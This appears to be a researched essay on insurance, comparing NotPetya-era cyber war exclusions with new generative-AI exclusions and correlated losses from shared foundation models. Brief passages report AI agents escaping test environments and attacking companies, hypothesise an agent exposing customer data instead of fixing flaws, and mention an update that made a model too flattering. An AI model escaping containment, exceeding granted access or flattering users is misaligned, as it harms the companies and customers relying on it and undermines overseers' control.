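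The clauses are less clear about how severe an attack must be for the exclusion to apply. A broker at Marsh complained to Dyson in 2023 that nobody had explained what "major detrimental impact" meant, though the LMA argued that the rest of the wording made it clear. Three years later, Simmons & Simmons still described the thresholds as untested. It is unclear, for example, whether the exclusion would still apply if a country restored its security within days. The firm also expects tension over timing, because policyholders need money quickly after a large attack, whereas insurers need time to find out who was behind it. It suggests that insurers may pay for the immediate response while reserving the right to refuse the rest.

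The wordings also vary between insurers. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) is nearly identical to LMA 5567A, but the association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) lists dozens of alternatives, including several from Zurich, the insurer in the Mondelez case. Some of AIG's clauses do not treat a state as impacted if the attack affects only the policyholder. Simmons & Simmons found that many exclusions outside Lloyd's were still identical or close to a standard war clause from before the Second World War.

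These differences matter most to large companies, which may buy cover from many insurers at once, as Merck did. One layer of a company's cover could then exclude an attack that the next does not. In *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus*, Rosanes (2026) writes that claims get stuck on such mismatches and on slow attribution. The article covers a US indictment of 17 hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Because the indictment described intrusions into commercial targets, Rosanes thought cyber policies should probably pay.

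An attack during a war could be harder to classify. In March 2026, amid fighting between Iran, Israel and the United States, hackers aligned with Iran claimed responsibility for a significant attack on the US medical device company Stryker, according to Brown & Brown's *Cyber War Exclusions in Focus*. Under LMA 5567A, an insurer would need evidence that Iran had directed or controlled the hackers. Their sympathies and their claim of responsibility would not prove this. But if the insurer could also show that the attack was part of the war, it would not have to prove a serious effect on the United States.

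Insurers could instead exclude catastrophes directly. Carey Olsen's *Reforming the 'War Exclusion' in the context of rising Cyber Warfare* describes Bateman's proposal for two separate exclusions. The first would be based on the scale or nature of the losses, whoever caused them, and the second would be a narrow exclusion for cyber losses from physical war. The first would address accumulation more directly than any war clause does. Insurers would not have to identify the attacker, but they would still have to agree on what counts as a catastrophe. A policyholder could also lose cover because of how many other companies were hit.

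### Silent AI and the general-liability exclusions

Insurers are now making similar changes for AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes "silent AI" as the counterpart of silent cyber, with ordinary policies covering AI losses they never mention. The main changes so far are to commercial general liability insurance, which pays when a business is liable for injuring someone or damaging their property. The NotPetya lawsuits concerned policyholders' own losses, whereas these AI disputes would usually begin with someone else's claim against the policyholder.

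Many US insurers build their liability policies from standard forms drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced optional endorsements, which insurers can add to those forms to exclude generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's descriptions of them:

| Endorsement | What it excludes, if it arises out of generative AI |
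|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only, a category that includes defamation |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

An insurer worried mainly about chatbots defaming people could choose CG 40 48 and keep covering physical harm. CG 40 47 excludes much more. It defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including text, images, audio, video and code.

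Insurers exclude AI mainly because of accumulation, the risk that one fault leads to many claims. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line, which could let through a whole run of defective goods before anyone noticed. This could produce thousands of identical claims where there would once have been a single bad unit. Insurers also have little loss history to help them estimate how often this might happen, so they may not know what to charge.

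This concern is serious, but CG 40 47 does not match it closely. The exclusion might not apply even to Lyons' example, because a vision system that only accepts or rejects parts may not "create content or responses" in the relevant sense. But the endorsement can remove cover for a single, isolated injury, because it has no threshold for the size of the loss or the number of policyholders affected. In that respect it resembles LMA 5564, which excludes every state cyberattack, more than the LMA clauses that target severe ones.

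### How far "arising out of" could reach

The phrase "arising out of" broadens the exclusion further. US courts often take it to require only some causal connection, so AI might not have to be the main cause of an injury. Suppose a ladder manufacturer uses a chatbot to draft its assembly instructions. An engineer checks and edits the draft but misses an ambiguous step, and a customer who follows it falls. The customer would probably make an ordinary claim about defective instructions, but the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI because the chatbot wrote the ambiguous step.

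Code could cause similar disputes. If a programmer used an AI assistant to write a few lines of a machine's control software, the insurer and the manufacturer might argue over whether those lines contributed to an accident. They might not be able to tell which lines the assistant wrote.

The manufacturer would have some of the same arguments as Merck, including that the insurer must prove the exclusion applies. But CG 40 47 names generative AI, and it is less of a stretch to apply "arising out of" to a minor cause than it was to apply "hostile" to a cyberattack. A policyholder may therefore find this exclusion harder to defeat than the old war clause.

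Brokers have raised much the same objection. In October 2026 John Doyle, chief executive of Marsh, said a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Doyle wanted insurers to learn more about how AI changes exposures and how losses accumulate, and noted that there had been very few claims so far. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, said that where AI is a development of an existing risk, it will be "impossible to unbundle" from the other causes of a loss. He accepted that there might be risks unique to AI that insurers had never considered, but he was not certain.

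Marsh has the same commercial interest here as it had in the debate over NotPetya, but Studer's point is strong and will get stronger as companies use AI in more of their ordinary work. The lack of claims is weaker evidence. It suggests that AI has not been costly for liability insurers so far, but a few years without claims is too short a period to show much about correlated losses.

It is not yet clear how widely insurers will use the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators to let them use the ISO endorsements, and that she expected insurers to adopt them soon. But most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September 2026, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, also by Rosanes.

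Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reported in October 2026 that some UK insurers were replacing implied AI cover with affirmative wording across major commercial lines, while US insurers remained focused on exclusions. Affirmative wording would spare the ladder manufacturer an argument about who wrote a sentence, but it would not reduce the insurer's accumulated exposure. An insurer that affirms AI cover in thousands of policies still has to decide how much it could afford to pay if many policyholders claimed at once.

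## Whether correlated AI failures resemble NotPetya

How much an insurer could owe at once depends partly on how many of its policyholders use the same AI model. Many companies build their AI products on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models from a few providers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) attributes more than 80% of deployments to three providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). The paper argues for a much larger AI insurance market, and Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. The 80% figure comes from outside research, but it measures market share and doesn't show how much of that use could lead to an insured loss.

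### One cause, many victims

The M.E.Doc update let NotPetya's attackers into companies' networks, but the malware then had to spread from machine to machine, partly through a flaw in Microsoft software. A flaw in a foundation model would usually reach every customer using the faulty version directly, because the model normally runs on computers the provider controls.

However, the damage would probably vary more between companies than it did with NotPetya. NotPetya did much the same thing to every computer it infected, whereas a model that starts misreading dates might ruin one company's deliveries and only inconvenience another's staff. Insurers may not know which policyholders are most exposed. *Machine State of Mind*, a report from the risk analytics firm CyberCube, points out that an outside scan can show that a company uses Anthropic's Claude, but not easily what the company uses it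 for.

Providers are only one possible source of correlated losses. Trout and colleagues also discuss several others, some of which involve AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little or no human oversight:

| Source | How it could affect many policyholders | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | A flaw reaches every product built on the model | In 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, a week after releasing it |
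| Cloud hosts | An outage disables the agents that run there; three companies supply about 60% of cloud services | Cyber insurers have modeled such outages for years |
| Application developers | A bug in a popular product exposes all its customers | Researchers found a flaw in Salesforce's agents that could have leaked customer data |
| Common vulnerabilities | One attack works on models from many developers | Researchers have demonstrated attacks, but none has caused a major loss |
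| Interacting agents | Agents set off reactions in one another, like trading programs in a flash crash | Experiments and small incidents |
| Changes in law | A ruling or statute makes many companies liable at once | Unexpected legal changes helped bring US liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s |

A shared vulnerability most resembles NotPetya, especially if agents pass a malicious instruction to one another. A change in law resembles it least, because the models could work exactly as before and a company couldn't protect itself by switching providers.

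Trout and colleagues also give reasons why a failure might do less damage than the market shares suggest. Each provider offers several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways. Most application developers keep a backup with another provider. The technology also changes so quickly that vulnerabilities may not last long. This is an advantage over 2017, when many companies had not installed the fix Microsoft had already issued for its software. A model provider can fix a hosted model for all its customers at once, though a bad update would also reach all of them.

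Backups help most when a provider goes offline, because customers notice immediately and can switch. They help less when a model keeps running but gives wrong answers. Trout and colleagues note that agents often produce plausible but incorrect output while appearing to work normally. NotPetya's victims knew within minutes that something was wrong, whereas companies using a faulty model might not find out for weeks, while losses could build up.

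CyberCube's preliminary estimate of insured losses from a recent Amazon Web Services outage was $38 million to $581 million, according to Business Wire. The top of that range is about a fifth of what NotPetya cost insurers. This is some evidence that the market can absorb an outage, but it is little guide to the losses from a model that keeps running while performing badly.

### Can insurers cover provider concentration?

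In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to map which AI risks insurers are willing to insure. They compared 55 threats, from false output to deepfake fraud, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations as covered, silent, excluded or without a public position. Of the 461 combinations with a public position, 52.7% were covered, 27.5% silent and 19.7% excluded.

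These percentages describe what insurers advertise. If a product page named a threat, the coders counted it as covered without seeing the contract, and Leung and colleagues accept that a stricter method would find substantially less cover. The Merck and Mondelez cases depended on the meaning of a few words in a policy, so a study of marketing material can't predict who would win a similar dispute over AI. The study is more useful for finding gaps, because insurers have little reason to hide cover they want to sell. No product in the study covered losses accumulating across many policyholders after a provider failure.

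Leung and colleagues explain this gap with six traditional tests of whether private insurers can cover a risk. Provider concentration passes two of them, because the failures are random and policyholders do not control them. Insurers can partly assess the probability from providers' incident reports. It fails the other three:

- **Independence:** every company using the failed model could suffer a loss at the same time.
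- **Bounded loss:** the possible total keeps growing as more companies adopt the model.
- **Affordable premium:** a price that reflected the largest possible loss would be more than customers would pay.

The first of these is the strongest. The second is overstated, because every policy has a limit and an insurer can't owe more than the sum of its limits. The third is a matter of degree. In the earlier example, 1,000 policies have $1 million limits, and there is a 1% yearly chance that one cause triggers them all. The insurer would need about $1 billion to be sure of paying every claim. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, each premium would include $50,000 for them and $10,000 for expected claims. Probably few companies would pay $60,000 for $1 million of cover. An insurer with plenty of unrelated business could charge less, because the same capital would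 also support its other policies.

NotPetya had already shown that one supplier's software could lead to claims from many companies, and insurers struggled then too because the losses were not independent. Leung and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the case when they call provider concentration the one genuinely new problem in their study. The new element is that a few suppliers may serve so many different kinds of business.

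### Losses without an attacker

War exclusions depend on who carried out an attack, but an AI failure may not involve an attacker at all. CyberCube's framework, which CyberCube (2026) announced in September, divides AI losses into six families:

- legal claims over a model's design, such as copyright and privacy claims
- bad information that a person then acts on
- bad decisions that an AI system makes itself
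- physical harm, such as an injury caused by a self-driving car
- attacks that use AI or exploit its weaknesses
- failures in the AI supply chain, including provider outages and compromised models

Of the six families in the framework, only attacks always involve someone with bad intentions. Laux and colleagues note that AI can cause harm even when it works exactly as designed. They include a grid for comparing the families with 11 types of insurance policy, but leave it blank because the answers depend on each insurer's wording. A company therefore can't use the framework to find out whether anyone would pay for its loss.

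In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked companies without direct human instruction. The developers reported no damage, but insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their policy wordings, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Most cyber policies assume that a specific security event, such as unauthorized access, causes the loss. An agent can cause a loss using access its owner deliberately gave it. If a company asked an agent to fix security flaws and the agent instead used one to expose customer data, the incident would closely resemble a hack, but there would be no obvious hacker.

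Cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how their existing policy language applies to AI. QBE says its cyber policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. That doesn't settle whether they cover losses when an AI agent makes an expensive decision within its permissions. Claims Journal reports that some insurers may treat that as a non-cyber event. Jenny Soubra of Verisk told Reuters that parts of the industry were discussing exclusions for events in which one model or platform contributes to losses at many organizations.

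Attribution to a state could still matter for some AI losses. If a government's hackers corrupted a model and the provider sent it to customers, the event would closely resemble the M.E.Doc attack, and insurers could invoke the state-attack exclusions they wrote after NotPetya. Those exclusions would not apply to an accidental flaw.

### A faulty update at 1,000 companies

Suppose 1,000 food distributors use agents built on the same foundation model to run their refrigerated warehouses. The provider releases a faulty update that makes the agents misread temperature data. Over a weekend, they turn down the cooling and overwrite stock records. Food spoils, the distributors lose several days of business, and some customers fall ill after eating food that left the warehouses before anyone noticed the problem.

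The distributors would naturally claim for the spoiled food under an all-risk property policy. The war exclusion would not apply. CL380, the cyber clause that Merck's insurers had not used, probably would not apply either, because it concerns computers used to inflict harm. But some newer cyber exclusions also mention computer errors, and property policies often exclude faulty design or changes in temperature. The distributors would find it harder to claim for the overwritten records unless their policies, like Merck's, treated corrupted data as physical damage.

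A cyber policy's state-attack exclusion would not apply either, but the policy still might not pay. If it requires unauthorized access, the insurer could point out that the distributors had authorized the agents. Some cyber policies also cover accidental system failures, including failures at a supplier, and these might pay for the lost business. The distributors would have to prove that the policy covers their loss, whereas in Merck's case the insurers had to prove that an exclusion applied.

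Liability insurance would normally cover the customers' illnesses, since food poisoning is a common claim for a food business. But an insurer that had added ISO's broad AI exclusion could argue that the illnesses arose out of generative AI. It would have a good chance of winning, because the agents run on a generative model whose mistake led directly to the spoiled food. Leung and colleagues coded ISO's endorsements as excluding only three of their 55 threats, but warn that a broad reading of "arising out of" could exclude many more.

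A distributor could therefore own all three policies and collect on only one, or none. It might also disagree with its insurer about how many losses it had suffered, as Mondelez did over its two sets of servers. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. They suggest that AI policies should specify what makes several losses count as one, such as a shared dataset. For the 1,000 distributors, the policies could name a shared model update.

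Unlike NotPetya's victims, the distributors could try to recover money from the provider, a large, identifiable company. Insurers that paid the claims could often pursue the provider themselves. Recoveries might be small, though. Leung and colleagues note that providers offer some protection against intellectual property claims but will not accept open-ended liability for everything their customers build.

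### Limits and exclusions

Trout and colleagues report that insurers currently control correlated AI losses with low limits and exclusions. Standalone AI policies offer up to $50 million, far less than the largest companies will want. A low limit protects an insurer against one very large claim, a serious problem in NotPetya, where two policyholders accounted for most of the insured loss. It is less effective against many moderate claims. If all 1,000 distributors claimed the full amount of a $50 million policy, insurers would owe $50 billion.

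An exclusion for provider failures addresses the shared cause more directly. Trout and colleagues call this the most workable approach for now and suggest excluding losses from outages, systemic defects and hallucinations (false output that a model presents as true) in the underlying model. If insurers applied this literally, they would also exclude losses from a single false answer that harms one customer, which are not correlated losses. An exclusion could instead apply only when a failure affects many companies, but then a distributor's cover would depend on what happened to its competitors.

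Insurers would also have trouble proving that the provider was at fault. The distributor might have configured its agents badly, and Trout and colleagues say that it is often impossible to tell which party caused the failure without proper technical logs. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a similar warning, in a report by the insurer AXA XL and the security firm S-RM, that investigators need records of prompts, responses and the agent's actions. Proving fault may be harder than attributing NotPetya to Russia. Governments investigated that attack and published their conclusions, but no intelligence agency is likely to investigate why a warehouse agent misread a temperature.

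### Pools and catastrophe bonds

Companies could also share the risk through a mutual pool, which members pay into and which covers their losses, often with reinsurance above a certain level. Leung and colleagues think this could work in sectors where companies use AI in similar ways. But the distributors would gain little from pooling, because they would all need the money in the same week. They would do better in a pool whose members used different models, or one with substantial outside reinsurance.

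Trout and colleagues propose a different kind of pool, in which model developers insure one another against catastrophes. They cite the mutual that covers US nuclear operators, which rewards good safety practices and inspects its members' plants. Developers would know far more about the risks than an ordinary insurer, and each would have a reason to watch the others. However, there are only a few leading developers, so the pool would have few members to share a very large loss.

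Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from investors, who put up the full amount in advance and earn interest, but lose some or all of their principal if a defined event occurs. The money's availability does not depend on an insurer staying solvent, which is useful in a disaster that hits many policyholders. But this funding is expensive, and Trout and colleagues estimate that such bonds make up only about 0.5% of the cyber market.

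AI bonds have no agreed trigger yet. An outage lasting a set number of hours would be easy to measure, but the distributors' model never went offline, so a bond with that trigger would pay nothing. A bond that paid when total claims passed a threshold would fit the losses better, but investors would have to wait for insurers to count the claims.

### Terrorism insurance as a precedent

The remaining option is a government backstop, a public promise to pay part of insured losses above a set level. The main US precedent is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed in late 2002 after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Insurers had responded to their losses from the attacks by excluding terrorism from commercial policies, and construction projects stalled because lenders required terrorism coverage, according to Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop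 Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026).

The program requires commercial property and casualty insurers to offer terrorism cover, but customers do not have to buy it. Once insured losses exceed $200 million, the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible and may have to recover part of the money later, according to an outline by NAR (2026), the US realtors' association. Trout and colleagues say the program gave insurers the confidence to return to the market, but they call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness. They prefer the US nuclear system, in which ordinary insurance pays roughly the first $500 million and the industry collectively pays about $13 billion more before the government contributes.

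The terrorism program also shows how quickly cover can disappear. When it lapsed briefly in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had already filed with state regulators took effect automatically, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office. AI exclusions do not take effect automatically, but many are ready to use. Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved more than 80% of the forms insurers have filed. After a large AI loss, insurers could add these exclusions as policies came up for renewal, without spending months drafting new ones.

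The current terrorism risk insurance program expires at the end of 2027. The House voted on June 29, 2026 to extend it to December 2034 (InsureReinsure, *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034*, 2026). The Senate also approved a seven-year extension in September, but the two bills set different thresholds and Congress had not reconciled them as of September 29 (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026).

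An extension would not help the food distributors. The government pays only after it certifies an act of terrorism, and a faulty update is not one. In *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, Hermann questions whether the certification process would work even for a catastrophic cyberattack, since Congress designed the program for physical terrorism. A backstop for AI accidents would need a new law with a different trigger, perhaps the total insured loss from one provider's failure.

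Congress might not need to create a public program for an event the size of NotPetya, which did about $10 billion of damage, of which insurers paid roughly $3 billion. Trout and colleagues think a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, but they expect insurers to offer almost no cover for AI disasters above $50 billion. Leung and colleagues expect a public program to come last, after insurers have tried special limits, provider exclusions and pools, because no AI failure has yet caused losses large enough to force the government to act.
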